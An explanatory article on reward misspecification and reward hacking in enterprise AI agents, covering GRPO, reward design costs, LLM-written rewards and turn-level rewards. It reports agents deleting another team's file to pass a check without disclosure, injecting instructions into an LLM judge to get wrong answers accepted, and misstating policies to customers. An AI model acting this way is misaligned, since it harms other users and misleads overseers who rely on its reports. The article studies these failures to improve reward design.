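# Reward misspecification in enterprise AI agents: why hand-designed rewards for multi-step tasks are costly and error-prone

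## What an agent's reward is and how it can be wrong

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between an AI system's reward, which is the number its training increases, and what its designers want from the system. Researchers have documented it in game-playing programs, text summarisers and driving software. Companies now encounter it in enterprise agents, which are language models that carry out a company's multi-step tasks by calling tools, such as a log search or a refund form, and reading the results. Somebody has to decide what counts as doing such a task well and express that as a number, which is expensive and easy to get wrong when the task has many steps.

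### One outage, ten turns

For example, an online shop's checkout page might start returning errors at two in the morning. The company's agent receives the alert and searches the checkout service's error logs. It reads the response times of the payment service, which checkout depends on, and then the list of recent changes. After about ten rounds, it concludes that a configuration change the previous evening caused the errors by reducing the number of connections the payment service can open to its database.

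A turn is one round in which the agent writes or acts and receives a reply from a tool or a user. A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, turn by turn. In *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents*, Yang, Lozano and colleagues (2026) collected 819 trajectories of agents diagnosing faults in test applications at IBM. These contained 12,079 turns, or about 15 per attempt, so ten turns is on the short side for this kind of work.

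The simplest way to reward the outage agent is to give it 1 at the end of the task if it named the right cause and 0 if it did not. This is an outcome reward, which researchers also call sparse because it arrives only once. If somebody already knows the true cause, a verifier (a program that checks a result) can compute the reward. Otherwise, the designers may use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's work.

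Suppose the agent wasted turn 4 on an unrelated network graph and found the decisive configuration change in turn 7. An outcome reward of 1 gives both turns the same credit. Working out which turns caused the success is the problem of credit assignment. A per-turn reward, or dense reward, addresses this by rewarding the agent at intermediate turns, perhaps with 0.1 for each query that rules out a suspected cause, but somebody has to know what each turn was worth. Designers can train a process reward model to score the intermediate steps, but Yang and colleagues point out that such a model needs step-by-step labels, which are expensive and hard to obtain.

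### From reward to behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly attempts many tasks and receives a reward, or score, for each attempt. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely and the behaviour in low-scoring attempts less likely. Anything the designers care about but leave out of the reward has no direct influence on these adjustments.

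A raw reward is hard to interpret by itself, since a 1 on an outage that every attempt solves carries little information. Training programs therefore work with the advantage, which is how much better an attempt scored than comparable ones. An older method, PPO, trains a second model, the critic, to predict what score to expect. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped the critic and took the expected score from a group of attempts at the same task. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, saves a good deal of computation. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the advantage of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ attempts, each with a reward $R$ of 0 or 1, as

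$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If the outage agent tries the checkout incident four times and finds the right cause only on the first attempt, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then reinforces the first attempt and suppresses the other three. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model keep the changes moderate.

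Two properties of this formula matter for long tasks. First, with an outcome reward, every token (a word or fragment of a word) in an attempt gets the same value, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The wasted turn 4 therefore gets +1.73, the same as the decisive turn 7, and a sensible query in a failed attempt gets −0.58. These errors may average out over many attempts, since useful queries appear more often in successful ones, but longer trajectories require more attempts. Second, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks that the agent nearly always or nearly never solves. Each success gets +1 when two of four attempts succeed, but about +2.65 when only one of eight does.

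### What counts as misspecified

In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define misspecification in terms of a true objective, which designers cannot measure directly, and a proxy reward, which they use for training instead. The proxy is misspecified if it fails to preserve the true objective's preference ordering. This means that, for at least one pair of behaviours, the designers prefer one but the reward ranks the other higher or ranks them equally.

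Changing a reward's scale does not make it wrong, because the definition concerns only order. If the outage agent earned 10 points for a right answer instead of 1, every GRPO advantage above would be the same.

A less obvious error is a tie, where the reward scores two answers equally although the designers need one more than the other. *TRACE* (2026) trains agents to find the cause of a change that researchers have secretly introduced into a set of data. The agent earns no attribution reward for a wrong cause, partial credit for an incomplete description of the affected segment, a bonus for a complete description, and a small amount for an answer in the right format. It also submits evidence, which the researchers use for error analysis but leave out of the reward. An agent that guesses correctly therefore earns as much as one that supports the same answer with evidence. This tie is fine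 if the designers want only the right cause, but it is a misspecification if an engineer has to act on the diagnosis and needs to see the reasons for it. Wang and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of rewards based on checkable answers, which ignore how the model reached the answer.

A reward must also rank average results correctly, because training raises the average reward over many attempts. Suppose an agent earns 1 for the exact cause, 0.5 for the right service without the exact cause, and 0 for a wrong answer. The on-call engineers value these answers at 1, 0.9 and 0, because they can finish the job in minutes once they know the right service. The reward ranks single answers correctly. But an agent that guesses at the exact cause, and is right 60% of the time and wrong otherwise, averages 0.6 in reward, while an agent that always names the right service and stops there averages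 0.5. The reward therefore favors the first agent, even though its answers are worth an average of 0.6 to the engineers and the second agent's are worth 0.9.

Misspecification is a property of the reward and exists before any agent trains on it, whereas reward hacking is behaviour in which an agent gains reward by exploiting that misspecification. The US standards agency NIST describes reward hacking as training that converges on unintended solutions with a high reward. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it more broadly as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, which also covers a finished agent that cheats on a task it never trained on. If the verifier for the outage agent searches the final report for the name of the faulty component, the reward is misspecified from the start. Hacking begins only if the agent learns to list all forty components in every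 report.

A correct reward can also produce poor results. If the designers care only about whether the agent finds the right cause, a final reward of 1 or 0 ranks every attempt as they would, but the agent may still learn almost nothing from it. An agent that solves a hard class of outage once in twenty tries will fail all four attempts in a GRPO group about 81% of the time. Every advantage in such a group is zero, so the agent learns nothing from it. Running more attempts per outage or starting with easier outages would help. Per-turn rewards would also help, but they add more numbers that somebody can set wrongly.

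An agent can also learn the wrong behaviour from a correct reward. Suppose every outage in training followed a configuration change, so the agent learned to blame the latest change. When a full disk later causes an outage, the agent gives the wrong answer, which the reward would correctly score as 0. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and Wang and colleagues list it among the concepts close to reward hacking. Training on more varied outages might fix it, but a better reward would not. As a rough test, high reward for poor work suggests a problem with the reward, while low reward suggests a problem with the learning.

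### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts misspecified rewards into three kinds, using examples from road traffic. All three also apply to the outage.

Misweighting means that the reward includes the right considerations in the wrong proportion. In the traffic example, a city wants short commutes and, to save fuel, gentle acceleration, but sets the penalty for acceleration too low. Suppose the designers of the outage agent want a correct diagnosis in few turns, so they give a reward of 1 for a correct diagnosis and subtract 0.1 per turn. An agent that takes ten careful turns and is always right then earns 1 − 1 = 0. An agent that guesses after two turns and is right 30% of the time earns 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 on average, so training favours guessing. With a penalty of 0.02 per turn, the careful agent earns 0.8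 and the guesser 0.26. The designers cannot tell from the task itself which penalty to choose.

Pan and colleagues call the wrong-concept case ontological misspecification, in which the reward measures a different quantity meant to capture the same idea. For example, congestion can be measured by commute time or average speed, and one can improve without the other. In the outage example, the designers might treat the component with the most errors in its logs as the cause. That is often right, but it is wrong in the checkout incident, where the checkout service produces the most errors and the fault lies in the connection between the payment service and its database.

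A reward has the wrong scope when it measures the right thing in too small an area. For example, a city that monitors congestion only on its highways may push it into side streets. Diagnostic queries put load on the systems they examine, so the shop's designers might penalise load on the payment service. An agent can then earn more reward by running huge searches on the log store that all teams share, because the reward doesn't penalise load there.

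Pan and colleagues then tested the effects of such rewards as agents become more capable. They wrote nine deliberately misspecified proxy rewards for four simulated environments: motorway traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each proxy, measured their performance by the true reward, and varied the agents' size by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. More capable agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a certain agent size.

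A clear example is a motorway ramp where the true objective was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller models let their cars merge, which slightly slowed traffic on the main road. Larger models stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed, because the far more numerous cars on the main road no longer had to brake, but it also lengthened the average commute, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck. Testing only the smaller models would not have revealed this problem.

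In this sample, wrong concepts lowered the true reward more often than wrong weights did. The true reward fell in three of the four ontological cases, one of the four misweighting cases and the only scope case. The sample is too small to generalise from, and model size was only one measure of capability. In Riverraid, underweighting smooth movement did no harm as the models grew, but longer training on the same proxy eventually lowered the true reward.

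Pan and colleagues also checked whether the proxies were nearly unrelated to the true reward. They found a positive correlation in nearly every case, even in agents that had finished training, but hacking still occurred. This is a problem for companies because the natural way to check a new reward is to compare it with experts' judgement of past records. Agreement on those records is only weak evidence that the reward will match experts' judgement of new behaviour that emerges in training.

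The experiment is partly dated, since its agents were small networks in simulators, not language models. The researchers also built the flaws in on purpose, so the five-in-nine result doesn't measure how often real rewards fail. The pattern of a rising proxy and a falling true reward has lasted, and later work on learned rewards studies it as overoptimisation.

### How often agents cheat now

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often current language-model agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates were 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026)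 adds rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

In one failure, the agent's task was to make room in a build cache that it shared with another team. It removed a file of 9,100 megabytes that the other team was still using, and did not report this when it finished. This freed the space, and the check passed.

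Small gaps in the ranking mean little. Faisal's confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. The large gaps are meaningful, and they occur between models from the same company as well as between companies, as Google's three scores show.

The tracker tests finished models, however, and does not measure the quality of the rewards used to train them. A model may rarely cheat because its training rewards were sound, because its developer later trained it not to cheat, or because the scenarios are easy enough that honest work is the shortest route. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a separate test of agents that use tools, gives some support to the last explanation, since models with exploit rates near zero on the standard tasks had higher rates on harder variants. Simple hardening of the test environment also cut exploit rates by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of nearly 88%,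 without lowering task success. How often a model cheats can therefore depend on the loopholes available, and a company that further trains a well-ranked model on a flawed reward of its own cannot count on the score staying low.

### Why company tasks are harder

Language models have advanced fastest in areas such as mathematics, coding and games, where practice is easy to generate and a program can check the answer. Yang and colleagues explain why much company work is different. The records are few, noisy and often confidential, and because people take part in the processes, nobody can collect thousands more automatically. Self-play, in which a system generates its own practice by acting repeatedly, is rarely safe on live systems, since the outage agent would have to break the shop's checkout several thousand times. Checkable results are also scarce, both for the whole task and for each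 turn. Researchers can inject faults into a test system so that they know the right answer, but the agent then practises only on faults they thought to inject. The remaining option is to write a reward by hand for each task, and Yang and colleagues describe such rewards as "costly to construct and prone to mis-specification".

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an alternative to designing a reward by hand. It estimates a reward function that would explain recorded behaviour. The original form of IRL assumes that the records show experts at work. Contrastive IRL, the variant behind IBM's incident diagnosis agent, learns from which of two trajectories is better, so it can also use failed attempts.

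## What it takes to build a reward by hand

Most of the work of building a reward by hand lies outside the scoring formula. The agent can't learn on live systems, so it needs a copy of the workplace to practise in and tasks to attempt there. For each task, somebody has to work out the right answer and write a verifier or a rubric (a list of criteria for a grader) to check for it. During training, somebody also has to fix the grading whenever the agent finds a loophole.

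### A simulated computer shop

In *EnterpriseGym CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) describe one such workplace in detail. They work for Surge AI, which sells training data and practice environments to AI developers. Corecraft simulates the support department of an online shop for PC parts. The agent has 23 tools for working with more than 2,500 records of 14 types, including customers, orders, warranties, promotions and component compatibility rules. The records depend on one another, so answering a single customer's question can mean checking an order, the compatibility rules and the warranty terms. The designers also included problems found in real company data, such as conflicting timestamps and searches that cut off their results without warning.

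One task asks for all the orders of a product in November. The search tool returns at most ten results per call. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a leading model at the time, got ten orders, which went back only to 18 November, and reported them as the complete list. A grader can catch this mistake only if somebody has counted the matching orders in the simulated records.

Domain experts wrote Corecraft's tasks and the rubric for each. A typical criterion is that the response should point out that a power supply is too weak for the customer's graphics card. An LLM judge checks the agent's final response against every criterion, and the reward is the share of criteria that the response meets:

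$$r = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \mathbf{1}[\text{criterion } c \text{ satisfied}]$$

Here $C$ is the set of criteria for the task. Mehta and colleagues report results under a stricter rule that counts a task as passed only if $r = 1$.

Partial credit helps training because attempts that all fail can still receive different scores, which GRPO needs to compare them. But an agent can earn a higher reward while passing less often. Suppose a refund task has ten criteria, all of which must be met to pass. One agent meets nine every time but always gets the refund amount wrong, so it scores 0.9 and never passes. Another meets all ten in 60% of its attempts and five in the rest, so it scores 0.8 on average and passes 60% of the time. Training on the share of criteria met favours the first agent. It also implicitly gives a formatting criterion the same weight as the refund amount.

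Mehta and colleagues used this reward to train GLM 4.6, a large open model from Z.ai, with GRPO and 16 attempts per task. After one pass through the training tasks, its pass rate under the stricter rule rose from 25.37% to 36.76% on tasks it had not seen. It also improved on tests that Surge did not build. On the retail part of τ²-Bench, a test of customer service agents, its score rose from 68.7% to 76.1%. On Toolathlon, which has 108 long tasks in 32 applications, its score rose from 18.8% to about 25%, and the number of tasks it solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19. These gains make it unlikely that the model had only learned the quirks of one simulated shop.

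The experiment doesn't show that the expensive parts were necessary. Mehta and colleagues trained only one model and did not compare Corecraft with a cheaper version that had simpler rubrics or machine-written tasks, which they leave to future work. They also work for a company that sells expert-built environments, so they have an interest in the answer.

### What the parts cost

The paper on Corecraft gives no price, but Barber and Denain report prices for similar work in a study for the research group Epoch AI. They interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at start-ups that build environments. Several said one task costs $200 to $2,000, though a complex software engineering task can in rare cases cost $20,000. Many of the interviewees sell tasks, but a researcher at one of the newer labs, which buy them, confirmed the range.

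For the workplace itself, *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports a cost of about $20,000 for a copy of a website. Kourabi and Patel write for SemiAnalysis, which sells research rather than tasks. One of Epoch's interviewees mentioned a cost of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack.

At these prices, 1,000 tasks cost between $200,000 and $2 million. Adding one workplace, simple at the low end and elaborate at the high end, brings the total to between $220,000 and $2.3 million. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. If the quoted range is for non-exclusive tasks, exclusive rights to 1,000 of the most expensive ones would cost $8 million to $10 million. A company might well want exclusivity if the tasks reveal how its business works.

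Most of the money goes to tasks because a buyer can spread the cost of the simulated workplace. One simulated application may support hundreds of tasks, and Kourabi and Patel note that labs reuse the copies they buy for later models. Software engineers build the workplace, but each new task needs professionals in the field to design it, write the expected solution and specify how to score it.

Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for a civil rights lawyer and up to $120 for a software engineer, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Even if the seller took no margin, $200 would buy half an hour of the lawyer's time and $2,000 would buy five hours. Half an hour is not long to invent a realistic case, solve it and anticipate the wrong answers that a grader might accept. Typical pay is probably well below these top rates.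 Mercor, one of the largest recruiters, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or only about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that labs should pay more for RL tasks. Their company, Mechanize, builds such tasks. They assume that each attempt at a task will soon use 500,000 tokens, that tokens cost $15 per million, and that a training run makes 64 attempts at each task. Compute would then cost $480 per task for one run (500,000 × $15 × 64 / 1,000,000) and $2,400 for five. A lab that saved a few hundred dollars by using a poor task would waste most of that compute. When they wrote, they thought $500 per task was a sensible minimum, and they expected this to rise to a few thousand dollars within a year.

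The argument is sound for a lab with a frontier model, but it weakens quickly for smaller projects. With 16 attempts per task, as in the Corecraft training, the same calculation gives $120 per run, and a company that trains a small open model pays far less than $15 per million tokens. For that company, expert time may well cost more than computing.

Buying records of work may not be cheaper than buying hand-built tasks. 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the trade in training data, reports prices in China of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for one record of user behaviour. A record of a complete piece of work can cost about 10,000 yuan ($1,500), which is within the price range for a hand-built task. Estimating a reward from records therefore saves the most money for a company that already has them, as IBM does for its own test systems.

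### Bad tasks and fooled graders

Estimates based on a price per task hold only if the tasks work. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Performance with Reinforcement Learning via Verifiable Feedback Loops* (Chan, Kalmath and colleagues, 2025) describes two projects at Scale AI, another seller of training data, in which checking the tasks took much of the effort. For an insurance company, experts wrote 506 questions about financial data, along with the database queries that answer them. Many of the queries used the current date, but the data were historical, so a correct query could return the wrong result. The team had to replace every date function with a fixed date.

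For a law firm, practising lawyers wrote and checked about 4,000 questions and answers on 30 contracts, but some were still unusable because of missing data, wrong labels or disagreement between lawyers. Chan and colleagues found that leaving 500 such examples in a training set with 2,750 good ones made the model 5% less accurate. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, has similar problems even though human engineers had already screened its tasks. OpenAI audited 138 of them, and 虎嗅 reports that 59.4% of those had substantial faults.

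The law firm project also needed a repair during training. An LLM judge compared each answer with the lawyers' reference answer. The agent learned to phrase its answers so that the judge treated part of them as its own instructions and accepted wrong answers. Chan and colleagues then gave the judge a more careful prompt and scored the same models again.

| Model | Original judge | Repaired judge |
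|---|---|---|
| Agent after 100 training steps | 71% | 56% |
| Agent after 300 training steps | 90% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1, no extra training | 65% | 64% |
| GPT-5, no extra training | 76% | 73% |

Between steps 100 and 300, the training score rose 19 points while the agent's accuracy under the repaired judge fell 24. The two outside models' scores barely changed, so the repaired judge was not simply stricter with every model. Anyone watching only the training score would have kept the worse agent. Barber and Denain's interviewees named robustness against this kind of exploit as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said checking for it takes "many many iterations". Calibrating a judge against human graders adds further expense.

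A grader can also need repair because it checks too little, even if no agent has tricked it. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Arora, Nigam and colleagues (2026) describe a platform they built at Uber AI Solutions for training customer support agents. An outcome-only reward compares the final state of the database with the correct one and ignores what the agent tells the customer. About 40% of the attempts that earned this reward misrepresented a constraint, and about 3.8% contained fabrications. For instance, an agent could issue the correct refund but misstate the refund policy to the customer.

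Arora and colleagues responded by adding checks to their reward for forbidden values, unnecessary records created by the agent, and factual claims that don't match what the tools returned. A separate efficiency score covers invalid and repeated calls, errors, required tools and the number of steps. Somebody has to decide how much each part counts, which brings back the problem of wrong weights. Arora and colleagues do not report how much the additions reduced the 40%.

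### How well experts write rewards

All of this assumes that experts with enough time and money can translate a goal into numbers. Booth, Knox and colleagues tested that assumption in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) with 30 people who had studied or used reinforcement learning at four US research universities. Seventeen were PhD students, and the others ranged from advanced undergraduates to one postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a training algorithm and its settings for a very small task.

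The task is a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The true objective is to spend as few of the 200 steps hungry as possible. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Participants could have entered the true objective as the reward, with 1 for the two states without hunger and 0 for the other two. Every available algorithm could have learned from that reward, but 97% of participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent.

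Booth and colleagues then computed the best behaviour under each submitted reward and compared it with the best behaviour under the true objective. 83% of the rewards led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners. So more than half of the participants submitted a reward that fails in some layouts, though they had only four numbers to set.

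In a study by Booth and colleagues, one participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. These are reasonable ratings of each state, but training adds up the reward over the whole attempt, so the best strategy is to stay at the water and drink forever. The agent collects 0.3 for most steps there, while a long walk to the food risks the penalty for thirst. The study found that 83% of participants rated states one by one in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

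The designers of the outage agent could easily make the same mistake. Suppose they give a reward of 0.1 for each query that rules out one of forty components and 1 for naming the right cause. An agent that rules out two components and then names the right one gets 1.2, while an agent that rules out all 39 components that didn't cause the outage and then gives a wrong answer gets 3.9.

The study also found that participants tuned their rewards to one training algorithm. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on all of these participants' rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22, a discarded reward clearly beat the submitted one under at least one algorithm. For example, under one algorithm, one participant's discarded reward kept the agent fed for about 28 steps per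 attempt, while the submitted reward kept it fed for about 0.2.

The 68% sounds worse than it is, because the threshold for "clearly" was only four extra steps out of 200. A larger computer experiment gives firmer support. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for the same grid and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. Then they changed the discount factor, which sets how much later reward counts, and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. A company that tunes a reward on one model may therefore have to tune it again when it switches to a newer one, although nobody has repeated this experiment with language-model agents.

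The participants had an hour, much less time than a company would spend, and most were students. But they had a precise statement of the true objective and only four numbers to choose, which is far easier than scoring a support conversation. In a separate survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% said they too had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

### Letting a language model write the reward

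If people are slow and unreliable at writing rewards, a language model might do it instead. Eureka, a 2023 system, made this idea popular in robotics. A language model writes several reward functions as code, and the system trains a simulated robot on each and keeps the best. The model then revises the code using statistics about each component of the reward. On standard movement and handling tasks, Eureka's rewards matched or beat expert-written ones.

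Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, reran Eureka with GPT-5 writing the rewards. On 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm, these rewards led to success in 87% of attempts, compared with 74% for the hand-written rewards that came with the tasks. On four harder tasks for a simulated humanoid, Eureka succeeded in 52% of attempts, while the hand-written rewards mostly failed. But the humanoid often did not follow the instruction. It was supposed to walk up to a package, keep contact with it and push it to a target, but it threw the package there instead. Eureka's statistics could not show this because a thrown package and a pushed one both count as delivered.

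Lee and colleagues' system adds a model that analyzes videos of the robot. It splits the instruction into steps, scores each step, explains what went wrong and revises the reward code. In the package task, the humanoid soon reached the target every time but leaned on the box with its torso. The model detected the weak hand contact and rewrote the reward so that forward movement counted only while both hands touched the box. The instruction-following score rose from 0.30 to 0.68. Across all four humanoid tasks, that score was 0.70, against 0.47 for Eureka, but the success rate was somewhat lower, at 42%. GPT-4.1 assigned the instruction-following scores, and it may miss some of the same errors as the GPT-5 model that revised the rewards, because both are OpenAI models.

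Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes in reward design in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. They asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write rewards for grid puzzles in which an agent must, for example, find a key and open a door. On one puzzle, agents succeeded in 2.3% of attempts without any extra reward, 58.3% with a reward the model wrote in one go, and 100% with a human-written reward. The standard deviation between runs with the model's rewards was 47 percentage points, so some of these rewards worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all.

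Two kinds of error recurred. The first, which Wang, Tang and colleagues call reward flooding, occurs when small rewards for routine actions add up to more than the reward for finishing. One reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding about 5% of the time. The second was misreading the interface, such as confusing one action's code with another's. A full description of the interface removed those errors from the reward functions used in training.

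To repair the rewards, Wang, Tang and colleagues briefly trained an agent on each one and checked the results automatically. For instance, a high reward with a low success rate triggered a warning about flooding. The model then revised its reward code, up to three times. Success on the key-and-door puzzle rose to 97.6%. On a harder corridor puzzle, it rose from 31.2% to 86.7%, compared with 29.2% for the human-written reward.

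The control experiments show that the diagnosis accounts for only part of the improvement. A model that received the success figures without any explanation of typical failures reached 11.5% on the corridor puzzle. A fixed list of common failures, with no diagnosis of the particular reward, raised this to 70.7%. In the strictest comparison, models had full instructions for both the first draft and the repaired version. Across three language models and two puzzles, none of the six differences between the two versions was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Stronger models' first drafts also needed less repair. On the key-and-door puzzle, Claude Opus 5's first draft averaged 91.1% and DeepSeek V4 Pro's averaged 99.5%.

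For a company, writing the reward code may soon be the cheapest part of the job. Searching for a good reward costs more because each candidate needs a training run. Lee and colleagues used up to eight candidates in each of five rounds, or up to 40 runs per task. That is affordable for a simulated robot, but at Mechanize's figure of $480 per task per run, 40 runs over 1,000 agent tasks would cost $19.2 million.

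Automatic repair also needs an independent way to tell success from failure. When Wang, Tang and colleagues tried their method on simulated running robots, which have no finish line, the program recorded every attempt as a failure with a high reward. It warned of reward hacking each time, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward code. A company can supply the success signal for its outage agent by injecting a known fault into a test system. If nobody has established the cause of a real outage, a language model can write the reward but has no success rate to correct it with.

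## Airline and sales agents: hand-set rewards for each turn

An airline's customer service agent is easier to grade than most enterprise agents. If a customer asks to cancel a flight, a program can check the database afterwards to see whether the agent cancelled the right one. But the conversation may take dozens of turns, and a single reward at the end gives little information about which turns mattered. Designers may therefore want to add smaller rewards along the way. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) added such rewards at the company Amity, and their first set seemed to make the agent worse.

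### Seven values for an airline agent

The agent trained on the airline tasks of Tau-Bench, a public test in which a language model plays the customer. Each task lists the correct tool calls and the database state they should produce. After each attempt, a verifier compares the database with this target state and gives an outcome reward of 1 or 0. Modecrua and colleagues added a reward for each turn, based on what the agent did in that turn.

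| Action in the turn | Reward | Why it looks sensible |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call with correct arguments | 1.0 | This is the work the customer asked for |
| Correct tool with some correct arguments | 0.5 to 0.99 | A near miss is better than a wild guess |
| Read-only lookup | 0.3 | The agent needs facts before it can act |
| Database change that is not on the list | 0.1 | The agent is at least trying to solve the problem |
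| Message without a tool call | 0 | Talking alone changes nothing |
| Call that causes an error | −0.1 | It wastes a turn |
| Repeated call | −0.2 | The agent could otherwise collect the same reward twice |

The reasons in the last column are a reconstruction, but Modecrua and colleagues say they set the values by intuition. Few people would object to any of the values. An agent that cancels a reservation without looking it up first is dangerous, so a reward of 0.3 for a lookup seems, if anything, a little low.

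### Why the lookup reward had so little effect

The training method was MT-GRPO, an extension of GRPO that scores single turns as well as whole attempts. It compares each turn's reward with what other attempts at the same task earned at the same turn. The advantage of turn $k$ in attempt $i$, which has $K$ turns, is

$$A_{i,k} = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} A^{I}_{i,l} + A^{O}_{i}$$

where $A^I$ is the advantage from a turn's own reward and $A^O$ is the advantage from the final outcome. A turn therefore gets credit for its own reward, for the rewards of all later turns, and for the result.

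In one Tau-Bench task, a customer flatters the agent while asking it to cancel two reservations and change a third. The untrained model looked up the reservations correctly and understood the cancellation policy. But it then called the cancellation tool with the wrong reservation number, and it failed the task after 56 turns. A good reward would not have penalized the correct lookups.

The hand-set values did not achieve this. A lookup earned 0.3, but its average advantage was only about +0.05, probably because most attempts look something up at a similar point. The outcome advantage in failed attempts was about −0.87. Modecrua and colleagues report a combined advantage of −0.65 for lookups, so training made lookups less likely. They do not explain why this differs from −0.82, the sum of the two averages. Nearly correct calls had the same problem, as their advantage went from +0.11 to −0.11.

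This explains why the lookup reward did little good, but it does not show that the reward did harm. With an outcome reward alone, every turn in a failed attempt, including lookups, would get −0.87. Lookups in successful attempts get a positive value with or without the lookup reward. Since lookups were equally common in successes and failures, the negative and positive values should roughly cancel.

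A second explanation in the paper is more convincing. Modecrua and colleagues calculated how much of the training signal came from each kind of turn. With the outcome reward, 86.4% came from turns where some attempts made the correct call and others did not. With the hand-set turn rewards, that share fell to 47.5%, and 26.5% came from lookups and unlisted database changes, where differences between attempts hardly affected whether the agent succeeded.

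### Recalibrating the values

To repair the rewards, Modecrua and colleagues developed a procedure that starts with records of past attempts. They collected 5,952 of these and sorted every turn into one of the seven categories by comparing its tool call with the list of correct calls. Then they measured how well each category separated passes from failures. Fully correct calls separated the two very well, with a frequency of 68.4% in passing attempts and 1.3% in failing ones. Lookups were about equally common in both, at 50.1% and 50.0%.

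Next, the designers set each category's reward in proportion to its correlation with success, or to zero if the correlation is weak. Finally, they compute the advantages these rewards would produce and check their signs. If a category that should be encouraged has a negative advantage, they collect new attempts and start again, though two or three rounds were enough.

The lookup reward fell from 0.3 to 0, and the reward for an unlisted database change went from 0.1 to −0.1. Lookups are necessary, but if nearly every attempt includes them, they cannot explain why some attempts fail, and the agent doesn't need a reward for what it already does. For a weaker agent that often skipped lookups, they would correlate strongly with success, and the same procedure would give them a positive reward. The right values therefore change as the agent learns, and Modecrua and colleagues plan to recompute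 them during training.

The procedure still relied on human judgement. Errors separated failures from passes at least as sharply as correct calls did, with 88.0% on the failing side and 12.0% on the passing side. A strictly proportional rule would have made the penalty for an error about as large as the reward for a correct call, but the designers kept it at −0.1. Someone also has to write a list of correct calls for every task. An agent that reaches the right result by a route not on the list is penalized along the way.

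Even the reward of 1.0 for a correct call was unreliable, because a simple comparison can treat two equivalent tool calls as different. The calls may differ only in the order of their fields, in empty fields, or in whether a number appears as text. Modecrua and colleagues wrote a comparison that ignores these differences and report that it removed 23.5% of "false positives", although their examples describe correct calls that the old comparison would have rejected.

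They also changed the advantage formula to reduce the outcome's influence. The outcome now counts 10% less for each turn that separates it from the turn being scored, so after 20 turns about 12% of it remains. The formula keeps the separate outcome advantage at 30% of its former weight. In a recalculation on the recorded attempts, these changes removed both sign errors.

### How much of the gap comes from the rewards

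Modecrua and colleagues trained two open Qwen models, one with about 30 billion parameters and one with 4 billion. They tested both on 50 airline tasks from Tau2-Bench, a revised version of the benchmark, with four attempts at each task.

| Training | 30B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 63.8% |
| MT-GRPO, outcome reward only | 68.0% | 64.6% |
| MT-GRPO, first hand-set turn rewards | 54.0% | 57.3% |
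| Recalibrated turn rewards | 69.5% | 66.7% |

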